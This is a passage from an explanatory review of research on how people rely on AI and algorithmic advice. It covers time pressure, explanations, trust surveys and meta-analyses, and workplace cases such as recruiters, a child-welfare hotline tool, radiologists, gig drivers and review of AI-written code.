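The extra reliance may have been justified. Without the AI, the pathologists' average error rose from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3 under the countdown, so their own judgement deserved less weight. Suppose that the AI's typical error was the same as an unhurried pathologist's and that their errors were unrelated. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to call-centre forecasts, the best weight for the AI's advice would be 0.50 without the countdown, and with it

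15.3² / (15.3² + 13.6²) = 0.56

The experiment found almost exactly that increase. The AI's true error may have been different, but the calculation shows that a modest rise in reliance under time pressure isn't in itself a sign of bias.

In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, wrong advice led people to abandon a correct judgement as often with the countdown as without it. They were judging whether a sample had enough tumour cells for DNA sequencing, and this happened in 19 of 280 cases in each condition, or about 7 per cent. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points against 19.4, which the researchers take as a sign that time pressure makes the bias more severe. With only 19 cases in each condition and widely scattered errors, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

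In an emergency medicine experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 written cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants made more correct decisions with a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than with no AI support, even though the recommendations were sometimes wrong. A summary alone did not significantly improve decisions compared with no support, but it wasn't significantly worse than the summary with a recommendation either.

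Neither kind of support slowed decisions. By the time the recommendation appeared at the end of each case, many participants had formed a view and used the recommendation to check it. Everyone worked under a time limit, so the experiment shows that advice can help experts under time pressure, but not how that pressure changed their use of it. The researchers also scripted the AI's output. They point out that choosing the right moment for a recommendation is much harder in a real emergency, where information arrives out of order.

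Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, also studied timing, but with a longer task. Their 393 participants read a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and wrote an essay defending a decision on a civic problem. They had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

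| | Better essays with 10 minutes | Better essays with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot from the start (first third or throughout) | Yes | No |
| Work alone first (chatbot in the last third or never) | No | Yes |

Having 30 minutes instead of 10 greatly improved the essays of people who started without the chatbot, but did little for those who had it from the start. With 30 minutes, those who had it from the start also remembered less of the documents. They apparently didn't use the extra time to do the reading that the chatbot had let them skip.

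Zhi and colleagues scored the quality of the work but not whether people accepted good or bad suggestions. Their results suggest that the best time for advice depends on the deadline. Someone with ten minutes can't read everything, so an early summary is better than nothing. With half an hour, she can form her own view first and then compare the chatbot's answer with it.

### Help that costs money or comes rarely

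The last of the maze studies measured how much people valued explanations. Its 76 participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for a reward of 100 credits, and solving it with an explanation as well, for a smaller reward. The reward with an explanation started at 50 credits, then fell to 25 for participants who accepted it and rose to 75 for those who declined. Five such choices showed how many credits each participant would give up for an explanation.

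People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in the middle-sized maze than in the smallest one. In the middle-sized maze, they gave up about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one. These differences were tiny, since 19 credits were worth about two cents, but the amounts followed the order the benchmark would predict.

People may pay for explanations that don't improve their decisions. In the first maze study, the drawn route had no clear effect on overreliance in the middle-sized maze, yet people in the last study paid for it there. The route probably made the work easier, which is useful even when it doesn't help people catch more mistakes. A company that judges explanations by what its customers will pay could end up with the ones that are most comfortable to use, even if others would improve decisions more.

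Giving people advice only some of the time can change how much they rely on it, even when the advice is free. One group in the alien experiment got advice at the start, advice after a first answer, or no advice, chosen at random for each puzzle. Without timers, this group followed more bad advice on the puzzles where it came at the start than did people who always got advice at the start. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. It disappeared under time pressure, perhaps because the timers had already increased overreliance.

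Neither experiment gave people a fixed number of checks to use as they chose, though an officer who can review only 20 of 100 files faces that problem. A deadline makes it harder to spend time on any check, whereas a quota leaves each check as easy as before but forces people to choose between cases. To study this, researchers could give each participant 100 answers, let them check 20 without penalty, and compare the cases they pick with those where a check helps most.

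### Explanations in a hurry

An explanation that is slow to check loses most of its value under a deadline. In a hypothetical example, a user has 60 answers to deal with, and 12 of them are wrong. Accepting an answer takes five seconds. Checking it takes extra time but always reveals any mistake.

| What the user checks with | Extra time per check | Mistakes found in 20 minutes | Mistakes found in 10 minutes |
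|---|---|---|---|
| Quick explanation | 10 seconds | 12 | 6 |
| Slow explanation | 40 seconds | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| No explanation | 90 seconds | 2 | 0.6 |

Accepting all 60 answers takes five minutes, so cutting the total time from 20 minutes to ten leaves five minutes for checking instead of 15. With the slow explanation, a user finds 2.4 more mistakes than with no explanation if she has 20 minutes, but less than one more if she has ten. Time limits are likely to make links to documents less useful too. Kim and colleagues' participants seldom clicked on sources even with no deadline, and Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier work in which emergency physicians doubted they would have time to engage with medical literature.

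These experiments don't show whether people keep reading explanations when they are short of time. The pathologists had explanations on the screen, including outlines of the cells the AI had detected, and still gave its estimates more weight under the countdown. The alien puzzles also came with explanations, and overreliance rose when people were timed. But neither experiment compared advice with and without explanations or measured whether anyone read them. The maze studies varied the explanations but had no time limits.

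People could also have read every explanation in the alien experiment and still followed bad advice. Each explanation named a symptom that led to the recommended medicine, so a reader could quickly confirm that the medicine was acceptable, but the explanation didn't show whether another medicine was better. Half of the bad recommendations were for the second-best medicine. To reject one of those, a participant had to work through the rest of the rules, which is the kind of work people skip when a timer turns red.

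## Surveys and scenario studies of what people say they trust

The experiments described so far gave people an algorithm and recorded what they did with it. Surveys and scenario studies record people's opinions of systems they have never used, or that others use on them, such as software that screens job applications.

In a scenario study, people read a short description of a situation and say how they would respond. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025) used scenarios with participants from 20 countries. One scenario describes a booking app that suggests three restaurants for a dinner with friends. Participants rate from 0 to 5 how likely they would be to trust the app regularly and to recommend it. Another scenario asks the same questions about software that picks job candidates.

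What people say in surveys and scenario studies may not predict what they use. Respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly, and they have never seen the algorithm's advice turn out well or badly. They may also picture an alternative that they won't have in practice. Suppose a woman says she would rather have a doctor than an app examine a mole. If the next appointment is in six weeks and the app answers in a minute, she may use the app even though she still thinks a doctor would be better. Most scenarios also have no correct answer, so they can't show whether people trust an algorithm too much or too little.

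### Capability and personal treatment

In their meta-analysis *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled the results of many studies. They propose that people prefer AI to humans when they think the AI is more capable at the task and see no need for personal treatment, and prefer humans otherwise.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes research that pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People tend to favor AI when it has proved itself at a task and the task needs little personal treatment. Forecasting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting meet both conditions. Diagnosing skin cancer does not meet the second, because people want a diagnosis to take account of them as individuals, even though AI may do as well as a specialist. Running an experiment with human participants needs little personal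 treatment, but AI has not proved itself at the task.

Coders rated each task for the AI's perceived capability and for the need for personal treatment. Qin and colleagues then split the tasks at the median of each rating, and the table shows the results. Effects are in standard deviations, as in Haag's analysis of explanations, and a positive figure means a preference for AI. The last column gives the range in which the researchers expect the effect to fall in 80 per cent of similar settings.

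| AI's rated capability | Need for personal treatment | Average preference for AI | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

On average, people preferred AI only when both conditions held. This was still true when Qin and colleagues removed eight outliers or excluded the lower-quality studies. Thirteen coders also rated 93 decision contexts for how much they involve logical reasoning and how much they involve emotion, but neither rating could replace capability or personal treatment as a predictor.

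The ranges are wide, though. If the effects in the first row follow a bell curve, people would still prefer the human in about 28 per cent of settings that meet both conditions. The need for personal treatment made little difference where people thought AI less capable. Aversion was strongest where people thought AI less capable and the task was impersonal, but the gap between the last two rows shrinks from 0.30 to 0.11 without the outliers.

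The coders rated tasks, which differ in many ways at once. Skin cancer diagnosis is more personal than sales forecasting, but it is also more dangerous, more private and traditionally a doctor's job. Any of these differences could cause the aversion. To show that personal treatment matters by itself, researchers would have to vary it within one task and randomly assign people to the versions. The speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues provide this kind of evidence about capability.

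Giving each task a single rating also hides differences between people. In MIT Sloan's example, a recruiter considers the ranking of CVs impersonal, while the applicants consider it very personal. The pooled articles date from 2000 to 2022, so the coders' view of what AI can do may not match what participants in the older studies believed.

### A small average aversion

Two other meta-analyses from 2025 found that people, on average, slightly prefer humans to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 effects from 76,142 people and found an average effect of −0.21. With an effect of that size, if one person rates an AI and another rates a human doing the same job, the human gets the higher rating about 56 per cent of the time.

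Responses varied widely around the average. People responded worst to robots and other AI with a physical body, and less badly to AI assistants or "mere algorithms". They were more negative about AI in transport and public safety than in business. Aversion was also weaker in studies that more closely resembled real life, and in recent years it has fallen close to zero, particularly in judgements of how competent AI is. A study that asks people to imagine a robot driver may therefore be a poor guide to how they feel about software they already use.

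In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) pooled 287 effects from 136 studies and found an average effect of −0.15. They then estimated how acceptance changes with each feature of the AI or the study, controlling for the other features.

| Feature | Change in acceptance | Effects with this feature |
|---|---|---|
| People see the AI as more capable than humans | 0.48 | 21 |
| The AI handles many kinds of task | 0.28 | 37 |
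| People know what data the AI uses | 0.14 (p = 0.06) | 76 |
| The AI is reliable, with few errors | −0.08 (not clear) | 78 |
| People can see how the AI works | −0.26 (not clear) | 7 |
| The AI acts by itself instead of advising | −0.34 | 153 |
| The AI looks or talks like a human | −0.38 | 18 |
| Participants can earn a bonus | 0.36 | 72 |
| The study measures behaviour, not attitude | −0.27 | 160 |

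Capability had the largest positive effect, in line with Qin and colleagues. The result for seeing how an AI works is very weak evidence, because only seven effects came from studies that showed people how the AI worked. The result for reliability seems surprising given the experiments in which people followed a more accurate model more often. But those experiments changed only how often a model was right, while Li and colleagues compared different studies, most of which probably varied in much more than reliability.

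The last two rows bear on whether stated preferences predict use. People accepted AI less when researchers measured behaviour, which includes intentions to use AI as well as actual use, and more when they could earn a bonus. The two effects add up to 0.09, so people whose choices can earn a bonus may accept AI about as readily as people answering a questionnaire without one. This may be why Li and colleagues found no clear difference between attitudes and behaviour (−0.12 and −0.17) before they allowed for other features.

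We can learn little about ordinary life from either kind of measure, because only seven of the 287 effects came from real settings. Acceptance rose by about 0.02 a year, and at that rate a gap of 0.15 would close in seven or eight years. Zehnle and colleagues found a similar trend. But the three meta-analyses draw on much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had covered separate sets of studies.

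### Stakes and statistical knowledge in 20 countries

The study with the restaurant app had 1,921 participants, who each rated 12 scenarios. Six had low stakes, such as recommending music or sorting email, and six had high stakes, such as supporting court decisions or controlling a car's brakes. Participants also answered 14 questions that tested their knowledge of statistics.

People trusted algorithms more in the low-stakes scenarios than in the high-stakes ones, and the gap was wider among those who knew more statistics. The published estimates imply that someone who got half the statistics questions right rated the low-stakes algorithms 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the high-stakes ones on the five-point scale. Someone who got every question right trusted high-stakes algorithms about 0.6 points less, and low-stakes ones 0.3 to 0.6 points more, than someone who got every question wrong.

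The researchers conclude that statistical knowledge helps people see that a model with high average accuracy can still fail badly in individual cases. That may be right, but inattention could produce the same pattern. People who rush through a survey will get more statistics questions wrong and tend to give every scenario a similar rating.

Explanations made no overall difference to trust, but the study tested them poorly. The "explanation" was one sentence, such as a statement that the algorithm "relies on clustering learning methods" and has shown high accuracy. Few readers would learn anything useful from the first part, and the second part is a claim of competence, so if trust had risen, nobody could have told which part was responsible. It is more surprising that the accuracy claim had no effect. The reason may be that it didn't include a number.

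Differences between countries were small. The researchers compared each country with Armenia, and only Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had statistically significantly lower trust, by 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12 points. With 19 comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance, and the British and American results only just reached it. The Japanese result is more convincing, partly because a 2023 survey by Gillespie and colleagues (cited in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*) also found that Japan had some of the lowest trust in AI.

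These figures can't represent national opinion because the researchers recruited people through social media, the average age was 26, and the analysis excluded the roughly 41 per cent of participants who gave incomplete answers. The strongest predictor of trust was self-rated familiarity with algorithms, data and AI. Each extra point of familiarity was associated with about half a point more trust, though some of that link may come from people who tend to give high ratings whatever the question.

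### Accuracy or transparency

People say they want algorithms to be both accurate and transparent, so asking about each separately reveals little about which matters more to them. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 online participants to imagine being responsible for buying a system for one of four purposes. Participants had to choose between a fully transparent system that was right 75 per cent of the time, a partly transparent one that was right 85 per cent of the time, and one that was right 95 per cent of the time but not transparent.

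Overall, about a third of participants chose each system. The following shares are a rough calculation from the published regression.

| Purpose | 95% accurate, not transparent | 85% accurate, partly transparent | 75% accurate, fully transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing an eye disease | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation | 31% | 34% | 35% |
| Hiring | 29% | 34% | 37% |
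| Credit scoring | 29% | 34% | 37% |

People favoured accuracy more in medicine than elsewhere. Based on the shares above, they were about 1.5 times as likely to choose the most accurate system in medicine as in hiring. The paper describes the probability of leaning towards accuracy as 1.88 times higher, but that figure is an odds ratio. The purpose, the wording and the need to justify the choice together explained only about 4 per cent of the variation, so people disagreed widely even about the same purpose.

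Those who chose full transparency accepted 25 errors per 100 cases instead of five. Transparency could make up for the extra errors only if it let users correct at least 20 of the 25 without changing any right answers to wrong ones. Nothing in the experiments on explanations suggests that people can do this with ordinary explanations. But people may want transparency for reasons other than accuracy. A rejected job applicant may want to know why she was rejected so that she can challenge the decision, and a hiring manager may have to defend it.

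Hunsicker and colleagues report that Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found people put accuracy ahead of interpretability when the stakes are high. The newer results suggest that this rule is too simple, because all four purposes had high stakes but people leaned clearly towards accuracy only in medicine. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that patients may not expect to understand a diagnosis however openly a doctor explains it, whereas people do expect reasons from an employer or a bank. The study had no low-stakes purpose, so it doesn't refute the earlier finding that stakes matter.

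Some participants read the systems' accuracy rates ("95 per cent accurate") and others read the equivalent error rates ("5 per cent errors"). The wording did not clearly change which system they chose, but those who read accuracy rates rated their chosen system as more competent and trusted it more, by about 0.2 points out of 5.

### Knowing how well an algorithm has done

In *Decoding algorithm appreciation*, Mahmud, Islam and colleagues (2024) combined a scenario with the judge-advisor method to compare what people said with what they did. The 327 participants imagined they were investors and predicted the value of the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, one month ahead. They then saw an algorithm's prediction and could revise their own. Of these participants, 177 also read that the algorithm's estimates were more accurate than those of professional advisers about 80 per cent of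 the time.

This information raised people's trust in algorithms. It also strengthened the link between general familiarity with algorithms and trust, perhaps because people who already knew something about algorithms could make more use of the figure. Familiarity with the stock market had no clear link with trust, but people who were more familiar with it gave the algorithm's advice less weight. The national security professionals in the experiment by Logg and colleagues behaved similarly.

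The average weight of advice was 0.45. Trust predicted it but accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. The published estimates imply that the performance claim would have raised the weight of advice by less than 0.1 if it had worked only by raising trust in algorithms. The claim may also have affected participants directly, since several said they had changed their estimate because of the claimed figure.

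At least one participant misread the claim that the algorithm beat professionals four times in five, writing that "the algorithm predictor has an 80% accuracy rate". An algorithm can beat professionals that often and still be badly wrong. If the advisers usually miss by 300 points and the algorithm by 290, the algorithm could be closer most of the time and still be almost useless to an investor. The 80% figure also didn't describe a real record, because the "algorithm" was the average of predictions by six people with experience of financial forecasting. Participants received the same €2.50 however accurate they were, so they had little reason to think hard about what the claim meant.

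### What people say and what they do

People's answers match their behaviour most closely when the questions are about an algorithm's competence. People say they prefer an algorithm that outperforms humans, and Reich and colleagues found that they choose an algorithm more often when they know it has a good record.

The agreement is weaker on personal treatment. The algorithm label increased reliance even in the dating experiment by Logg and colleagues, although few judgements are more personal. Scenario studies suggest that patients would rather have a doctor's diagnosis, but when Kornowicz and Thommes's participants had to decide, they followed a model more readily on heart disease than on football. This is probably because patients in the scenarios could have a doctor, while the participants judging heart disease had only their own guess. A hospital that wants to know whether patients will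 use a symptom checker at home should therefore ask them to compare it with what they would otherwise do at home, which may be nothing.

High stakes make people say they trust algorithms less, and the choices people made in Filiz and colleagues' business scenarios fit that. But Johnson's participants, who had to make the diagnosis themselves, overrelied more on the AI when they had more at stake. Someone can dislike the idea of an algorithm making an important decision and still rely on one when she has to make the decision herself.

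The gap between what people say they want and how they act is widest for transparency. Nearly all the students Haubitz and colleagues surveyed wanted explanations, but reading one made them follow correct advice less. A company could get more people to follow the advice by removing the explanation, but its customers would lose something they had asked for.

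## Evidence from algorithms used at work

Employees who override an algorithm may distrust it, or they may have information that it lacks. Suppose a retailer's system recommends sending 40 coats to a shop, but the planner has heard that roadworks will close the street for a month, so she sends 15. She may trust the system completely and still be right to override it, because its data didn't include the roadworks. Participants in laboratory experiments seldom have such private information, but professionals often do. To interpret a workplace study, we therefore need to know what the professionals knew, whether anyone could establish the correct answer, and what, if anything, the researchers assigned at random.

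### Stock for a fashion company's shops

In the laboratory, students followed a simple method less after reading how it worked. Employees at a large multinational fashion company, who decide how many products to send to each store, seem to have reacted similarly. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment there with two models that recommended quantities. Employees could interpret only one of the models. When they felt very uncertain about a decision, those using the uninterpretable model accepted more of its recommendations and performed better.

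Accuracy is an unlikely explanation, because the two models performed about equally well. But equally accurate models can give different advice. If a store needs 40 coats and one model recommends 30 while the other recommends 50, both are off by ten. A planner who expects to sell 48 will find the second recommendation easier to accept, whether or not she can see how the model works. An interpretable model is also usually simpler, so employees may have reacted to its simplicity.

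The correct quantity is only partly known in this kind of work. A shop that sells all 30 of its coats in a week might have sold 31 or 60 if it had stocked more. Planners may also have local knowledge that neither model has, so some of their rejections were probably sensible.

To find out why employees preferred the model they couldn't interpret, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 people, ten of whom made these decisions. They concluded that some employees rejected recommendations because they overestimated how well they understood the underlying process, which they called "overconfident troubleshooting". For example, a planner might see that a model uses last spring's sales, remember that the spring was wet, and add ten raincoats that the store doesn't need. She couldn't make this adjustment if she didn't know how the model worked.

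Employees were also more willing to accept the uninterpretable model's advice if colleagues they respected had helped to develop and test it. MIT Sloan recommends involving such colleagues when a company introduces an algorithm. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from interviews. A colleague's endorsement would also make employees more willing to accept a bad model, unless the colleague had tested it well.

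Explanations caused a different problem in another field experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022). When decision-makers saw which features had contributed to a prediction, their confidence in it showed confirmation bias. People tend to read these features as causes and compare them with what they already believe. A manager who thinks long commutes make people resign may therefore be more confident in a prediction when the explanation includes a long commute, even if the prediction is wrong.

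### Recruiters with better and worse algorithms

Someone who uses a very accurate algorithm may stop looking for its errors. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper still unpublished in December 2024, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters. He paid them their usual rate for an hour's work, plus up to $20 for accuracy, to decide which of 44 applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview.

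Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with an algorithm that was right about 75 per cent, 85 per cent or almost 100 per cent of the time. He told those with an algorithm how accurate it was. He knew the correct answers because he had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' mathematical skills. Software engineers had built the two less accurate algorithms from the same survey. The recruiters had instructions to consider only mathematical ability, so they had little useful knowledge that the algorithms lacked.

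Each recruiter judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 more without feedback. The table combines the published average for recruiters working alone with the estimated effect of each algorithm.

| | No algorithm | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Almost perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | — | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
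| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 85 per cent algorithm spent much less time on each application than those with the 75 per cent one, a statistically clear difference. But they took about as long as recruiters with no algorithm, so it is more accurate to say that the worse algorithm slowed people down than that the better one made them careless. The number of times recruiters clicked to see more of an application did not clearly differ.

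The evidence that the better algorithm led to worse decisions is weak. The gap of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, the group with the worse algorithm scored 7.37 and the group with the better one 7.16, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) reports that recruiters using the algorithm that was 85 per cent accurate overrode it often enough to lower accuracy to about 74 per cent. They would have done far better by accepting all its recommendations. Their main problem was therefore too little reliance, although they also missed some of the algorithm's errors.

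The published follow rates call for some caution. If "followed" means that the recruiter's decision matched the recommendation, the rates imply that recruiters rejected about 95 per cent of the mistakes made by the algorithm that was right 75 per cent of the time. That is hard to believe, because recruiters working alone were right only 72 per cent of the time and the instructions said the algorithm's mistakes were on close calls. The rates come from a regression with control variables, so they may differ from the raw shares of recommendations followed.

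Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two algorithms differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the better one performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the worse one performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. He suspects the wording mattered more than the numbers. The experiment changed stated competence and reliability together, so it can't separate their effects.

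Dell'Acqua also presents a mathematical model in which a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions even though the recruiter behaves sensibly. Suppose half of applicants are good enough, a correct decision is worth $10 to the recruiter, and she can always find the right answer with $1 worth of effort. She makes that effort only when the algorithm's score leaves more than a 10 per cent chance of error.

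| In the model | 75% accurate algorithm | 85% accurate algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Applications she checks | 80% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| Value of decisions minus effort | $9.10 | $9.35 |

With the better algorithm, the recruiter makes slightly more errors but still gains because she saves so much effort. Her employer may not see this as a gain, since her mistakes harm it but her effort does not. This conflict of interest is a better reason to worry about very accurate algorithms than the idea that they make people lazy. Employers could reward accuracy more instead of deliberately giving staff a worse algorithm.

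The almost perfect algorithm raised accuracy by 16.8 percentage points among recruiters with less experience in the field, but by only 10.9 points among those with more. Experienced recruiters may have been more willing to overrule it. In ordinary hiring, that could be useful because an experienced recruiter may know things about a job or an applicant that no algorithm has data on, but such knowledge was irrelevant in this experiment.

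### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced a tool to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool used county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, it labelled an investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

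Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw a miscalculated score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the intended scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of all reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. They overrode the label on the other 43 per cent, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

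Staff also often investigated reports whose score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the others. The county went on to provide services in more than half of the underestimated cases that staff investigated, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases, which suggests that the underestimated reports were more serious. When scores were too high, staff made a clear correction only among the highest scores.

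Staff could make these corrections without noticing the fault. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's correct history in the county's data system. A worker who read that history and ignored the score could have reached the same decision. These workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that someone who started afterwards might depend on it more.

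The researchers could not assign wrong scores at random, because that would have been unethical with children at risk. The fault probably affected some kinds of families more than others, because it replaced particular facts with zeros. The correct answer is also uncertain, because the intended score is only a prediction and the county could learn whether a family needed services only if somebody investigated. The same selective feedback can mislead a doctor who learns the truth only from the biopsies she orders.

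Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Yet that share rose from 58 per cent before the tool to 71 per cent after it. If the displayed score made no difference to these reports, it can't have caused the rise directly. Perhaps the tool made staff look more closely at the county's records in general, or something else changed at the same time.

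De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against treating agreement with the tool as trust in it. The tool's score estimated long-term risk, but staff also had to consider what the caller had said, whether the family had recently been investigated, and how many investigations the county had the resources for.

### Radiologists who had information the AI lacked

Hotline staff combined their own information with the algorithm's reasonably well. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper first issued in 2023, found that professional radiologists did this badly. Their preregistered experiment varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

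Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes in how radiologists revised their beliefs. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves.

An invented case shows how the mistakes interact. Before looking at an X-ray, a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. A shadow on the image multiplies the odds by four. The AI also reports signs of disease, and its report alone would multiply the odds by four.

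| What the AI noticed | Correct odds | Correct probability | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something she missed | 16 to 9 | 64% | 47% |
| The same shadow that she saw | 4 to 9 | 31% | 47% |

She always doubles the odds after a positive AI report, so her estimate is the same in both cases. Doubling is too little when the AI has found something new, and too much when it has only repeated her own evidence. To do better, she would have to know what the AI's report was based on, and an explanation might help.

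Another difficulty in radiology is that researchers must decide what counts as the correct diagnosis, usually by relying on later tests or other experts. When the AI disagrees with a radiologist who knows the patient's history, it isn't obvious which is wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. For example, the AI might read routine scans, while a radiologist reads those where the patient's history matters. The hospital would need a reliable way to sort the scans before anyone reads them.

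### When an override is justified

Professionals have good reason to override an algorithm when they have information it lacks, but not all overrides are good. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied people who intervened in a firm's algorithmic pricing. The interventions varied greatly in quality and could reduce profits, especially those that had looked likely to do badly beforehand. A firm that can predict which interventions will reduce profits could ask for a second opinion on those and leave the rest alone.

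In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca looked for behavioural explanations of why managers at the clothing retailer Zara departed from the prices recommended to them for clearance sales. Before attributing a departure to distrust or habit, a researcher has to consider whether the manager knew something relevant. The size of the departure isn't enough to tell, because a planner may have an excellent reason to cut a recommended delivery of 40 coats to 15 but no good reason to cut it to 38.

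A company could learn which overrides to encourage by having planners record the reason for each one before they know the result. Suppose planners cite local events for 100 overrides and say only that the number looked wrong for another 100. If the first set reduces the average error by six coats and the second raises it by four, the company should encourage the first kind. If it looked only at all 200 together, it would see an average improvement of one coat and miss the difference.

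### Gig drivers planning their week

People who use an algorithm repeatedly can compare its estimates with their actual results. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied this with 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash. Drivers told a tool when they were free and gave it either a limit on their working hours or an earnings target. The tool then recommended when to work and estimated their earnings.

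The researchers tested four ways of presenting the estimates. One gave average earnings for the week, and another gave them for each day. A third gave the average and a range based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of earnings. The fourth also included the range but used more cautious wording, stating what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

Chen and colleagues had expected that showing ranges would reduce trust by drawing attention to the tool's errors, but it increased trust. A likely reason is that a range changes what people count as an error. If the tool estimates $600 for the week and a driver earns $520, the estimate looks wrong by $80. If the tool gives a range of $450 to $760, the same earnings fall within it.

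Daily estimates and cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. A driver who doubts the tool may still have no better way to plan her week, since the platforms reveal little about demand. These measures don't show whether drivers who relied on the tool more also earned more.

Drivers who thought the estimates were more accurate also trusted the tool more and were more willing to rely on it. This link is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the display's effects, because the researchers controlled the display but not how well a driver's week went. Drivers who already trusted the tool may have judged its estimates more favorably. Drivers could also only partly check the estimates, because a driver who worked Friday night learned what she earned then, but not what she would have earned on Saturday morning.

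Drivers may know about a concert or a closed road that is missing from past data. This tool let them enter some private knowledge, such as their availability, before it calculated a schedule. That is often better than making people override a schedule afterwards, and it means drivers less often reject a schedule because of facts the tool could have used.

### Code review after a company doubled its output

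The algorithms in the studies so far gave a number or a verdict, whereas current AI coding tools produce large amounts of work that somebody has to check. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

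*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They mainly used Cursor and Claude Code, and the most recent model released in that period was Claude Opus 4.6. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

| | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
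| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer was 2.09 times its earlier level, but in their main estimate He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, of about 1.46 times, to AI. The share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9 to 15 per cent, a larger change than their description of the merge rate as essentially flat suggests. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

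Steady merge and revert rates don't directly show whether reviewers were relying on AI too much. Merging a change means accepting it, so the merge rate counts good and bad changes alike. A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the whole change instead of fixing it. The following invented figures show how overreliance could double without affecting the revert rate.

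| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Defective changes | 60 | 120 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 40 | 40 |
| Defective changes merged | 20 | 80 |
| Changes later reverted | 10 | 20 |
| Reverts as a share of proposals | 1% | 1% |
| Defects that nobody has noticed | 10 | 60 |

Reviewers accept a third of the defective changes before AI is introduced and two thirds afterwards. The merge rate rises only from 96 to 98 per cent if every change without a detected defect is merged. To measure overreliance, researchers would need to know which changes were defective, and nobody had established that independently at this company.

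He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes by the same author in the days after a merge. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they can't rule out defects that take longer to appear or code that becomes harder to maintain.

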